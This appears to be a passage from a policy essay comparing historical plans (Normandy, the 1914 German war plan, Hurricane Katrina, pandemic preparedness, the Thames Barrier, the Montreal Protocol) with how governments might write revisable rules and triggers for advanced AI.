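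These studies didn't track what happened when particular plans went wrong, and unsuccessful firms may analyse more because they are in trouble. Still, a plausible explanation for the difference is that in an unstable industry, some of the facts change before a thorough analysis is finished. AI policy has the same problem when a government spends two years on a strategy and the models it describes are obsolete by publication.

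An agency in a fast-moving field can decide quickly without thinking less. Kathleen Eisenhardt studied eight microcomputer companies for *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (1989) and found that the fastest decision-makers used more information and considered more alternatives than the slow ones. They relied on current operating figures and compared several options at once. The fast companies also tended to perform better, though eight companies is a small sample. The equivalent for an AI agency would be to review weekly data on what the newest models are doing and compare a few rough responses, instead of relying on one long forecast.

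## Emergencies and wars that did not follow the plan

Wars and disasters provide cases of planners who turned out to be wrong when many lives depended on them, which most of those experiments lack. There is no comparison group, since nobody fights the same battle both with and without a plan, but historians can ask the same four questions about each case.

| Case | What planners assumed | What happened instead | What people used anyway | What the plan made worse |
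|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normandy landings, 1944 | A steady advance with a pause at the Seine | Weeks of near-stalemate, then a rush to the German border | Training, ships, trucks, stockpiles | Armies ran short of fuel because the schedule was too slow |
| German war plan, 1914 | France would fall before Russia was ready | Russia attacked early and France held | The railway deployment | The government had only one way to start a war |
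| Hurricane Katrina, 2005 | There would be time and money to finish planning | The storm came first | Some ideas from an exercise | Little, as far as anyone can tell |
| COVID-19 in the UK | A flu that nobody could stop from spreading | A coronavirus that some countries contained for a time | A draft law, some stockpiles | Ministers felt safe |
| COVID-19 in South Korea | An outbreak mainly in hospitals | Spread through whole communities | Fast test approval, laboratories, tracing | Patients lost privacy |

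### Normandy, 1944

Some people who plan for advanced AI compare their work with the Allied invasion of German-occupied France, which Eisenhower commanded. The landings departed from the plan almost at once. Currents carried the first American troops at Utah Beach more than a mile from where they were meant to land, and their officers decided to bring the rest of the force in behind them. The British meant to take the city of Caen on the first day but needed more than a month.

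Before the Normandy landings, Allied supply planners had drawn lines on the map to show where the armies should be on each date. Seven weeks after the landings, the armies held ground that the planners had expected them to hold after two or three. Then they broke out, reached the Seine ahead of schedule and got to the German border by mid-September, which the planners hadn't expected until the following spring. The dates were wrong in both directions, as forecasts of AI progress have been.

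Most of what the planners had assembled didn't depend on the dates. Engineers had towed two artificial harbours across the Channel, and when a storm wrecked the American one in June, crews unloaded ships straight onto the beaches. When the armies outran their supplies in August, officers improvised a truck route, the Red Ball Express, using trucks and drivers that the planners had arranged to bring to France.

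The planning also had weaknesses. The planners hadn't arranged enough transport for a fast advance, so the armies ran short of fuel in September. They had studied the beaches in far more detail than the hedge-lined fields behind them, where tanks could barely move until soldiers welded steel teeth to the front of them. The military historian Martin van Creveld, in *Supplying War* (1977), argued that the supply planners were too cautious and that the armies got so far because commanders overrode the planners. His criticism is convincing about the schedule but less so about the stockpiles, since commanders who ignored the schedule still used them.

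### Germany, 1914

German generals expected to fight France and Russia at the same time, and assumed that Russia would need about six weeks to assemble its army. They planned to send most of their troops west through neutral Belgium, defeat France, and then move east. Historians call this the Schlieffen plan after Alfred von Schlieffen, who led the General Staff until the start of 1906. His successor, Helmuth von Moltke, changed the plan.

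The railways delivered the German army to the western frontier on schedule. But Russia invaded East Prussia in August, and Moltke sent two corps east. They arrived too late for the main battle there. In September, the French and British stopped the Germans at the Marne.

Germany's war plan had already done harm before the fighting began. In 1913, the General Staff had stopped updating its alternative plan, which would have sent most of the army east. On 1 August 1914, a telegram wrongly suggested that Britain would keep France out of the war if Germany fought only Russia. The Kaiser wanted to send the army east, but Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, told him that nobody could improvise the movement of a million men. A former head of the army's railway section later wrote a book arguing that the section could have managed it, but the Kaiser had only one plan ready that day. That plan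 also called for an attack on the Belgian city of Liège within days, which left little time for diplomacy, and the invasion of Belgium helped bring Britain into the war.

Historians disagree about how much to blame on the plan. Gerhard Ritter, who published Schlieffen's papers in 1956, saw it as a reckless military scheme that politicians had failed to question. Terence Zuber, in *Inventing the Schlieffen Plan* (2002), argued that Schlieffen's famous memorandum was never a war plan, because it used divisions that Germany didn't have. He thought generals built up its reputation after the war so that they could blame Moltke for not following it. Terence Holmes, Annika Mombauer and others rejected much of Zuber's argument.

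A dispute that matters more to planners is whether mobilisation schedules forced governments into the war. A. J. P. Taylor argued in *War by Timetable* (1969) that they did, whereas Marc Trachtenberg argued in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990) that leaders knew what mobilisation meant and chose it anyway. If Trachtenberg is right, the plan didn't cause the war. Even so, having only one plan meant that a war over Russia had to start in Belgium. Keeping the eastern plan current would have taken the General Staff some work each year, which seems worthwhile for a second option.

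### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

American officials who prepared for a hurricane in New Orleans anticipated the event well but didn't finish the plan. In July 2004, federal and Louisiana officials began working through an imaginary storm called Hurricane Pam. In the scenario, as described in Mother Jones' *Remembering Hurricane Pam* (2005), the storm surge topped the city's levees, over a million people evacuated, and perhaps 60,000 died. Hurricane Katrina flooded most of the city 13 months later. The Senate investigation's report, *Hurricane Katrina*, found that the scenario had foreshadowed the real storm and that internal slides at the Federal Emergency Management Agency had included a warning that Katrina could be worse.

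The contractor that ran the exercise told the U.S. Senate that the project was supposed to produce a "bridging document" between local and state plans and the national one. Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006) quotes Senator Susan Collins as saying that FEMA cut the funding. The organisers had planned to simulate an evacuation from a storm that breached the levees, but after the cuts they left out the evacuation and made the storm weaker. They also postponed a follow-up session until July 2005, a month before Katrina, so nobody wrote the remaining documents in time. The Senate committee thought Louisiana should have given more consideration to filling the funding gaps itself.

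State and local officials said they had used some ideas from the exercise and that these had reduced the damage. They may be right, though they were defending their own work. The exercise probably did little harm, because it gave people little reason to feel safe.

The planners in New Orleans wrongly assumed that they would have the time and money to finish their plan. People who plan for advanced AI could easily make the same mistake. Planners who may be interrupted should work on the most urgent part first, which in New Orleans was evacuating people without cars.

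### The UK's influenza strategy

Hallett (2024), who chairs the public COVID-19 inquiry, wrote in its first report, *Module 1 report*, that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. Under its planning figures, half the population would fall ill and 2.5% of those people would die, or up to 837,500 deaths in a population of 67 million.

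Neglecting prevention may have been a worse mistake than planning for the wrong virus. The strategy said it would almost certainly be impossible to contain a new virus, so it set out how to cope with the deaths and gave little attention to preventing them. Healthy people were expected to carry on with normal life as far as possible. Matt Hancock, who was health secretary when COVID-19 arrived, told the inquiry that this was a significantly bigger error than preparing for flu. He had an interest in blaming a document he had inherited, and he had been responsible for it for 18 months. But he is probably right, because a system for testing and isolating large numbers of people could have been adapted to a different virus. The government dropped the strategy almost as soon as the pandemic began and improvised a lockdown, for which it had no guidelines.

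Officials had earlier chances to find the mistake. In February 2016, Exercise Alice simulated an outbreak of MERS, a deadlier coronavirus. It produced 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing, a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation, and a briefing on how South Korea had handled MERS. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone, and nobody produced the briefing.

That October, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of a flu pandemic. They learned that Britain's plans couldn't cope with a severe pandemic. But the organisers had set the exercise in the pandemic's seventh week, so nobody had to try to stop the virus early. Fourteen of the exercise's 22 lessons had still not been fully acted on in June 2020.

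Having a plan and a process made people feel safe. Hancock said he was reassured that a board was working on the lessons from Cygnus, but the board didn't meet for a year from November 2018. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had all adopted the 2011 strategy, so all four governments shared the same mistake, and Welsh officials seem to have held off on their own work until the UK government updated the strategy.

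Some preparation did help. Officials had drafted an emergency bill for a flu pandemic, which gave them a start on the Coronavirus Act of March 2020. Plans for leaving the European Union without a deal, which never happened, also helped. Ministers told the inquiry that this work had given them about 15,000 extra staff to redeploy, and other witnesses said it had increased stocks of critical medicines. But the same work had taken people away from pandemic planning in 2019. It is hard to say whether the no-deal planning helped more than it hurt.

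### South Korea after MERS

South Korea, whose experience the British briefing was supposed to cover, had changed its laws and laboratories after the 2015 MERS outbreak. One traveller brought the virus into the country, and *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic* reports 186 cases and 38 deaths. The government then set up an emergency approval process for diagnostic tests and let regional laboratories run the tests, as *Comparison of the efficacy of COVID-19 responses* describes. It also equipped hospitals with isolation rooms and added an exception to privacy law for infectious disease emergencies.

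These reforms focused on outbreaks inside hospitals, according to *COVID-19 legislative response and challenges in Republic of Korea*. COVID-19 spread through whole communities, so legislators had to widen the laws during the pandemic. But an approval process for tests works in much the same way wherever a virus spreads. Officials began working with biotech firms soon after scientists published the new virus's genetic sequence, and had approved a test by the first week of February 2020. South Korea could run more than 15,000 tests a day that month, according to *Public Health Emergency and Crisis Management*, while Britain had to build mass testing from scratch.

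*COVID-19 in South Korea* notes that the government hadn't built specialised hospitals for infectious diseases or made its disease control agency independent of the health ministry. The new powers also did some harm, because officials published infected people's movements in so much detail that the national human rights commission objected in March 2020.

The reforms probably don't fully explain South Korea's low death toll early in the pandemic. People there remembered MERS, were willing to follow health advice and often wore masks already. The evidence that the reforms helped is stronger for testing, because officials created the approval process for tests in response to MERS and used it within weeks of the new virus appearing. But the new virus was another coronavirus, so the planners' guess was fairly close, and a very different disease would have challenged the reforms more.

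### Whether better-prepared countries did better

Comparing many countries avoids some of the problems of comparing two. The Global Health Security Index, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative and Johns Hopkins University published in October 2019, scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on how ready they were for an outbreak, and ranked the United States first and the UK second. Both then had many COVID-19 deaths, and early studies found that countries with higher scores tended to do worse. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* reported a correlation of 0.31 between index scores and deaths per million in the first half of 2020. If preparedness had helped, the correlation should have been negative. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* observed that, according to most published attempts to check the index, it had failed its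 first real test.

Later research often found the opposite, and there are three reasons why the answer changed.

Timing distorted early comparisons between countries' index scores and their COVID-19 death rates. The virus hadn't struck everywhere at the same time, so early researchers were partly measuring who had been hit first. *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) followed 20 European countries. The correlation between their scores and their reported death rates was +0.52 in July 2020, disappeared by the end of that year, and was −0.71 by the end of 2021. Four of the five countries with the lowest death rates in July 2020, including Bulgaria and Hungary, had some of the highest a year later.

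Reported COVID-19 deaths also depend on counting, because a country with good laboratories and death records finds more of them. *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic* put the world's excess deaths (deaths beyond the number expected in normal years) at 18.2 million by the end of 2021. Governments had reported 5.94 million COVID-19 deaths.

The third reason is age. COVID-19 was much more dangerous to old people, and well-prepared countries tend to have more of them. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, dealt with this by comparing each country's excess deaths with the number it would have had if people of each age had died at American rates:

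comparative mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ sum over age groups of (American death rate × number of people)

If two countries of 10 million people each have 9,500 excess deaths, their crude excess death rates are the same, but the country with fewer older people has done worse for its age mix. Suppose American excess death rates are 0.1% for people under 65 and 1% for everyone else. If the first country has 1 million older people, its expected toll at those rates is 9,000 + 10,000 = 19,000, and its ratio of actual to expected excess deaths is 0.5. If the second has only 200,000, its expected toll is 9,800 + 2,000 = 11,800, and its ratio is about 0.8.

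Across 183 countries, the correlation between index scores and excess deaths was a weak +0.11 before this adjustment and −0.39 after it. After the researchers adjusted for income, each extra five points on the index was still associated with a ratio 0.21 lower. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* shows a similar shift. At 300 days after each country's first case, a 10% higher score was associated with 3% more reported deaths. This changed to 7% fewer deaths after the researchers corrected for missing data, and to 10% fewer after they also corrected for age. Only the last figure was statistically significant, and the margin was narrow.

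This evidence for preparedness is weaker than it looks. Ledesma and colleagues used one institute's estimates of excess deaths, and the link disappeared when they used estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist* instead. They argue that those estimates depend more on reported deaths, which would bring back the counting problem. That is plausible, but according to the GHS Index website, some of the researchers worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, so they were testing their own organisation's index. Adjusting for age may also matter less among similar countries. Madden (2026), in *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, found that it hardly changed the ranking of the countries he selected.

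The index may also mostly measure how rich and well run a country is. In Goldschmidt's 20 countries, national income per person predicted excess deaths about as well as the index did. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, found that across 59 countries, those with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. But the link was weaker when advanced and emerging economies were analyzed separately, and it was not statistically significant in most years.

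Geography, which isn't a result of planning, also mattered, at least for some countries. *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* found that islands with longer strict border closures tended to have fewer excess deaths.

The index's separate parts are more informative about plans than its total. In the figures from Ledesma and colleagues, the mortality ratio had a correlation of −0.60 with government effectiveness, −0.23 with having a national plan for public health emergencies, and −0.12 with exercising response plans. The last of these could easily be chance. The figures suggest that a government's general ability to get things done matters more than whether it has a plan. They don't show that plans and exercises are useless, because the index relied on public documents and didn't measure whether anyone acted on them.

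### Plans that only reassure

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke used the term "fantasy documents" for plans in which an organisation claims it can control a danger that it has neither the experience nor the means to control. Their main function is to persuade regulators or the public that experts can handle the problem. The people who write them aren't necessarily lying, and may come to believe them.

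One of Clarke's cases is the plan for cleaning up a large oil spill in Prince William Sound, Alaska. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground there in 1989, the barge that should have carried the equipment was out of service and unloaded. The first response was due within five hours, but the barge took more than twice as long. Even a prompt response would probably have recovered little of the oil, because nobody had ever cleaned up most of a spill that large at sea. Clarke noticed that planners make such tasks look manageable by comparing them with familiar ones. American officials, for example, treated evacuating cities before a nuclear war as a larger version of evacuating them before a storm.

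Clarke's cases and the British inquiry suggest some warning signs:

- Nobody has ever done the task on the scale that the plan describes.
- The plan describes what will happen, but not who will do what. Hallett made this complaint about the 2011 strategy's guidance for a widespread outbreak.
- The authors can't show an inspector the staff or equipment that the plan relies on.
- Every drill has gone well, or nobody has fixed the problems that the drills found.
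- Regulators have read the plan, but the people who would have to carry it out have not.

A plan can show some of these signs and still be partly real. Britain did have stockpiles of protective equipment, although officials struggled to distribute them quickly. An AI company's plan to shut down an out-of-control model would be a fantasy document if the company's engineers couldn't find every copy. An auditor could check by asking them to list the copies the same day.

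Drills are a good way to expose this kind of plan, but they don't fix the problems they reveal. From 2003 to 2016, British exercises repeatedly exposed the same weaknesses in testing, tracing, isolation, border controls and spare hospital capacity. Hallett concluded that the reports had become "an end in themselves". She still thinks exercises are worth the cost, and recommends a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with outside experts to challenge its design. That would help with blind spots like the one in Cygnus, but not with the lack of money that stopped the work on Hurricane Pam. A government that pays for an exercise on an AI emergency should probably set aside more money to fix the problems it exposes.

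### Hindsight, and events that happen only once

All five cases are famous because something dramatic happened, so they are a poor sample of plans. If a plan prevents an emergency, there may be nothing for historians to study. An assumption's importance is also easier to see once it has failed. Hallett wrote that the strategy's flaws "were there for everyone to see", but George Osborne, a former finance minister, told her inquiry that as far as he knew, no Western treasury had planned for keeping a whole population at home for months.

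Pandemics, storms and wars also recur, so governments can learn from smaller ones. Before COVID-19, South Korea had a MERS outbreak in 2015 and contained another imported case in 2018, as *The Korean 3T Practice* reports. The transition to advanced AI may happen only once. Smaller AI accidents could prepare governments as MERS prepared South Korea, but they could also mislead them, as the mild swine flu pandemic of 2009 did by making British officials too confident. If no accident comes first, governments will have only exercises to learn from and no way to check whether they have imagined the right emergency.

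## Rules designed to be revised

Governments that can't rehearse the arrival of advanced AI could write rules they expect to revise. Regulators, flood engineers and diplomats have done this, and some of their rules have survived serious errors in the original assumptions. The method works only if people notice when conditions change and respond before the change does too much harm, which is harder with AI than with sea-level rise.

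### Too early to know, too late to change

The British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people could change it easily, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). A city in 1900 could have kept cars out of its centre but had little reason to, and by 1960 it had built its suburbs around them. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that harms are hard to see early because many appear only once people use a technology widely.

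Collingridge's main advice was to prefer decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply. He also recommended keeping several technologies available and choosing options with low fixed costs. Drawing on Lindblom, he advised against decisions that people can't take in small steps.

He listed some features that make a technology hard to correct: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power and the American space shuttle. The largest AI data centres arguably have all four. Competition also makes correction harder, because rivals may all try to go faster in the same direction without asking whether it is the right one.

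### Adaptive governance, and how rare it is

One answer to the dilemma is adaptive governance, which means designing rules and institutions in advance so that people can monitor and revise them as knowledge changes. Thomas Dietz, Elinor Ostrom and Paul Stern set out the idea in *The Struggle to Govern the Commons* (2003), a review of how people manage fisheries, forests and other shared resources. They argued that fixed rules tend to fail because the people who write them rely too heavily on what they know at the time.

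They also said a shared resource is easier to govern when monitoring is cheap, change is moderate, the users know and talk to one another, outsiders can be kept out, and the users support enforcement. Few real cases meet all five conditions. AI fits at least the second poorly, and whether it meets the first depends on what officials want to monitor, since counting chips is much easier than finding out what a model can do.

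McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for a stricter version in American government. To count as planned adaptation, a programme had to commit in advance to re-examining its own rules and gather new facts for that purpose. They collected 32 initiatives that were supposed to review existing rules, and only five met both conditions. Since they had looked for promising cases, the share among all American rules is probably much lower.

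Six initiatives were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers couldn't confirm that anyone had kept them. Some agencies changed rules without learning anything new about their effects. Others learned about the effects but left the rules as they were. The highway safety agency, for example, published studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case where it had used them to adjust a rule.

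The five successes covered air pollution, aircraft safety, medicines, human nutrition and animal feed. The air pollution programme is the most developed. Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to review its health standards every five years, and paid for a decade of research on airborne particles to inform the reviews. Regulators first limited visible soot. After studies linked illness more strongly to smaller particles, regulators changed the standard to cover particles under 10 micrometres across, and later those under 2.5. The reviews gave officials a regular occasion to correct a rule that had originally measured the wrong thing. But the agency missed its five-year deadlines and began several reviews only after opponents sued.

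In all five programmes, the people who assessed the evidence were separate from those who decided whether to change the rule. In aviation, for example, one body investigates crashes and another certifies aircraft. Congress made the investigators fully independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed on some DC-10 airliners and critics accused the certifying agency of resisting the investigators' advice.

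McCray and colleagues noticed that where they found planned adaptation, somebody outside the agency had imposed it. Officials worried that changing their minds would look weak, and that companies might not obey a rule that could soon disappear. Some said they barely had the budget to write new rules, let alone re-examine old ones. An AI agency will probably have the same worries, so legislators who want it to review its rules should write the reviews and their funding into the law.

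### Pathways instead of a schedule

A promise to review a rule doesn't tell anyone what to do if the rule turns out to be wrong. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, proposed a method for working that out beforehand. They tried it on the IJsselmeer, a large lake that supplies much of the Netherlands with fresh water in dry periods. In outline, the method goes like this:

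1. Define success, and list what is uncertain. For the lake, success meant no floods for 100 years, water shortages no more than about once a decade, and no harm to nature. The Dutch population in 2100 could be anywhere from 12 million to 24 million, and the sea could rise by 35 to 85 centimetres.
2. Find each policy's tipping point, the conditions under which it stops meeting the targets. The date when this happens is its sell-by date, which depends on the scenario. Existing policy looked adequate for about 30 years. Raising the lake by 10 centimetres would work until the 2050s, and raising it by 60 centimetres until some time between 2070 and 2090.
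3. Draw the routes. A map like that of an underground railway shows which policies people could switch to at each tipping point, and which switches make no sense.
4. Choose a few preferred routes. People who trust government control, people who put nature first and people who trust markets preferred different ones, but all three groups could start by using water more efficiently.
5. Add signposts, such as the area planted with thirsty crops, and set triggers, the values at which stated responses begin.
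6. Carry out the first actions, protect the later ones, and keep watching. Planning rules could stop people from building where a higher lake would flood them, so that raising the lake stays possible.

The trigger for a new policy has to come before the tipping point, when the old policy fails. If a new dam takes 15 years to build, the trigger has to come at least 15 years earlier. The forecast of the tipping point needn't be exact. Haasnoot and colleagues accepted an estimate that it would probably come in 50 years but might come in 40 or 60.

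The researchers acknowledged the method's weaknesses. Some signals are hard to read, since river floods vary so much from year to year that a trend could take decades to show. Politicians sometimes keep their targets vague, so nobody can say when a policy has failed. How long a policy lasts also depends on the target. Later modelling suggested that if the Dutch accepted a water shortage once every ten years, existing policy might last about 50 years rather than 30. The researchers also relied largely on expert judgement because they had no fast computer model of the delta. The exercise showed that planners could use the method, but not that it led to better results.

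### The Thames plan and its first revision

London has used the same approach to plan its flood defences. The Thames Barrier, which opened in 1984, is a row of movable gates that protects the city from storm surges. In 2002 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, began a six-year project to decide what should eventually replace or strengthen it. The project's central estimate was that extreme water levels would rise by 90 centimetres by 2100. Its first worst case was a rise of 4.2 metres, which scientists later cut to 2.7 metres.

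The planners drew up four main routes instead of choosing one of these figures. They could improve the barrier, add areas of land that could safely flood, build a new barrier, or build one with locks that could close as often as needed. Improving the barrier would cope with a rise of up to about 2.3 metres, and the most extreme case would require the barrier with locks. The routes hardly differ until the water has risen by more than 50 centimetres, so the planners could begin with work that every route needed and postpone the expensive choice.

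London Climate Change Partnership's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) gives the limits that start each stage. The work has to be finished before the limit is reached:

| What the agency watches | Limit | Work to finish first |
|---|---|---|
| Closures of the Thames Barrier | 50 a year on average | Raise defences upstream by 0.5 metres |
| Water level at Southend with a 0.1% chance in any year | 5.24 metres | Raise defences downstream by 0.3 or 0.6 metres |
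| The same measure at the barrier | 6.5 metres | Improve or replace the barrier, and raise downstream defences by another 1 to 1.5 metres |

The first limit gives engineers time to maintain the gates. With higher walls upstream, they can leave the barrier open during more high tides.

The Environment Agency checks its indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten (*Taking an adaptive approach*). The first check, reported in the agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), found that the sea had risen by about 4.5 millimetres a year between 1999 and 2014, slightly faster than the plan had projected. The University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) shows the acceleration more clearly over a longer period, with an average rise of 3.6 millimetres a year from 1990 to 2018, compared with 1.43 from 1911 to 2018.

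The first full update came in 2023, and the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists what changed. The agency brought forward the deadline for raising the upstream defences from 2065 to 2050, and the deadline for choosing the future barrier from 2050 to 2040. The original plan had favoured two barrier options, but the costs and benefits of all the options now looked much closer, so the agency kept them all open. It also found that it had overestimated the loss of tidal habitat by a factor of two.

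The change to the barrier decision is the most useful for other planners. The agency's forecast of its own speed had been less accurate than some of its forecasts of the sea. The new or improved barrier still has to be working by 2070, but the agency decided it needed 30 years, rather than 20, to get from a choice to a working barrier. It also raised its estimate of the planning time for the downstream defences from five years to between 10 and 15.

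This is good evidence that people can revise a long plan on schedule without abandoning it, but weaker evidence that the plan will protect London, because the largest decision is still more than a decade off. Adapting is also expensive. The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* puts the cost from 2023 to 2100 at £16.2 billion, and reports that estimated costs have risen by around 50% since 2012, partly because of inflation and partly because the defences are deteriorating faster than expected.

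### How a cut of half became a phase-out

Unlike the Thames plan, which has one agency in charge, the Montreal Protocol had to bind governments that didn't trust each other. McCray and colleagues mention it as an international case of planned adaptation. In 1987 its first members agreed to cut production and use of five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, to half of 1986 levels by the late 1990s. Scientists suspected that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light, but hadn't yet settled what was causing the hole over Antarctica.

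Within months, aircraft measurements and a large review of the data had greatly strengthened the case against CFCs, and the 50% cut was plainly too small. In 1990 the members agreed to end CFC production by 2000 in industrial countries and later in developing ones. In 1992 they brought the deadline for industrial countries forward to 1996, with a few exceptions.

Two parts of the treaty made this easier. One required members to reassess its controls at least every four years from 1990, with advice from expert panels. The other allowed them to tighten limits on chemicals already in the treaty by "adjustment". If members can't agree unanimously on an adjustment, a large enough majority can adopt it, and it binds every member without further ratification. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

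The London meeting of June 1990 adopted both adjustments and an amendment, so it allows a rough comparison. The adjustments took effect in March 1991, a little over eight months later. The amendment took effect in August 1992, more than two years after the meeting, and only for the countries that had ratified it. The adjustment procedure therefore saved time, though countries may also have found the amendment harder to accept because it required more of them.

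The procedure was only one reason the treaty worked. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and some could expect to sell the substitutes. Scientists could measure both the chemicals and the ozone. Limits on trade with non-members made it costly to stay out, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), also gives much of the credit to the technology panels, in which engineers from industries that used CFCs worked out how fast those industries could stop.

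AI meets the first of these conditions because only a few companies build the most capable models and even fewer make the most advanced chips. It lacks most of the others. A refrigerator maker could buy a different coolant, but an AI company has no equally profitable substitute for a more capable model. Governments also have no agreed measure of AI's danger that they could commit to halving.

### Whether AI leaves enough time

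An adaptive rule can work only if people can detect a change, decide what to do and act before the change becomes dangerous. London's planners easily meet this condition. Choosing and building a barrier takes 30 years, during which the sea would rise by about 11 centimetres at 3.6 millimetres a year, or about 22 centimetres at twice that rate. The planners can allow for either by starting a little earlier.

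AI progress tends to multiply. Suppose serious danger begins when AI agents can reliably complete coding tasks that take a person 160 hours, about a month of work, and that the length of task they can manage doubles at a steady rate. Then:

trigger = danger level ÷ 2^(response time ÷ doubling time)

The danger level and the rates here are invented, but they show how far ahead a government would have to act:

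| Time to detect, decide and act | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 80 hours | 57 hours | 20 hours |
| 12 months | 40 hours | 20 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 24 months | 10 hours | 2.5 hours | 2 minutes |

METR's 80% measure had reached three hours by April 2026, so three of the nine triggers had already been met. A government whose trigger is one of those three should begin acting instead of watching for it. The highest triggers would be hard to detect, because nobody using METR's tests could say with much confidence when an agent had reached 57 hours.

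A change of pace would also be more dangerous than it is in London. A government that expected doubling every four months and needed a year to respond would set its trigger at 20 hours. If the doubling time then fell to two months, the government would have only six months to respond.

Response times are often long. METR's investigation inside Anthropic took 11 weeks, which is only part of the time needed for detection. The European Union took about three years to turn its proposed AI Act into law. A five-year review cycle like the one for American air standards would be far too slow by itself, since a doubling every four months would mean 15 doublings between reviews.

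Governments can shorten the response by preparing the slowest parts in advance, as South Korea did with test approval. An AI regulator could be given legal authority ahead of time to order extra safeguards when a trigger is reached, so that it would only have to detect the trigger and act. Governments could also bar companies from releasing a model until independent testers have finished, so that a slow test delays the company instead of exposing the public. Regulators already treat new medicines this way, and they keep watching for side effects after approval. But a release rule for AI doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally, or stop a rival in a country without the rule.

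People can also slow AI development, whereas London can't slow sea-level rise. Slowing AI to gain time is therefore a possible response, though it depends on governments and companies agreeing to do so.

### Proposals for AI rules that change

Interest in adaptive rules for new technologies predates the current AI boom. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) reports on a 2016 conference that discussed such rules for self-driving cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine. Recent AI proposals usually adopt just one part of this approach.

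Some proposals concentrate on learning. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn that demanding strong evidence of harm before regulating can keep governments from acting. They would start with rules that produce evidence, such as duties to document and report risks. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani and many co-authors also want policy to help produce evidence faster, for example by encouraging tests before release and protecting outside researchers. These proposals address the early half of Collingridge's dilemma. They are fairly cheap and easy to reverse, so they make sense even if officials disagree about how dangerous AI is.

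Others focus on changing the rule. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts the state's governor convened, advised lawmakers to allow for changes to both the thresholds that decide which models a law covers and the metrics those thresholds use. California's frontier AI law of the same year requires a state department to review the law's main definitions annually from 2027. The department can only recommend changes, so this is closer to the Montreal Protocol's amendments. The European Commission can change the computing threshold in the EU's AI Act through a quicker procedure, which is more like a Montreal adjustment, but postponing the Act's duties required a new law.

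Mengesha's registry of crisis plans would add the missing responses, but none of these proposals yet combines triggers, prepared responses and scheduled reviews as the Thames plan does.

### Who gains from revising the rules

Every review gives companies another chance to weaken a rule. They can send lawyers and engineers each time, which a small charity may not be able to afford. McCray and colleagues suspected this is why public-interest groups rarely campaign for regular reviews. Expertise is a related problem. Genus and Stirling recall a scientist who dominated research on environmental lead in the 1930s and whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. In AI, many of the people who understand the newest models work for the companies that sell them.

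Separating the fact-finders from the rule-makers partly addresses the risk that companies will capture the rules, and it has worked fairly well in aviation. An AI version would need funding from outside the AI companies and a legal right to examine their models. Anthropic's redactions of METR's findings suggest that it would also need a legal right to publish the results. Fixed rules can be captured too, and a company that captures a permanent rule doesn't have to do so again at each revision.

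Companies also complain that they can't plan around rules that keep changing. A firm may prefer a poor rule that lasts to a better one that might change after it has spent the money. The usual reply is to keep the procedure fixed and announce what could change. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that a developer on the Thames can look up how high the riverside defences will need to be in each phase, even though the dates may move. This reduces uncertainty but doesn't remove it. A law without a review procedure isn't really stable in a field as fast as AI, though, because legislators are likely to amend it anyway, with less warning.

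Regulators and critics both worry that people may move a trigger just as they reach it, because that is when acting becomes expensive. AI triggers are easier to manipulate than sea levels, since a company can argue that a test was unfair or train a model to do well on it. It helps to treat dates and limits differently. The Thames planners changed the dates by which they expected to reach their limits, but kept the limit of 50 closures a year. An AI regulator could likewise update its forecasts freely, but change a trigger only on new evidence about the danger, with published reasons, and never while a company is about to cross it. It could also make the response automatic unless somebody with no stake in the product votes to stop it. A determined government could still override these rules, but it would have to do so in public.

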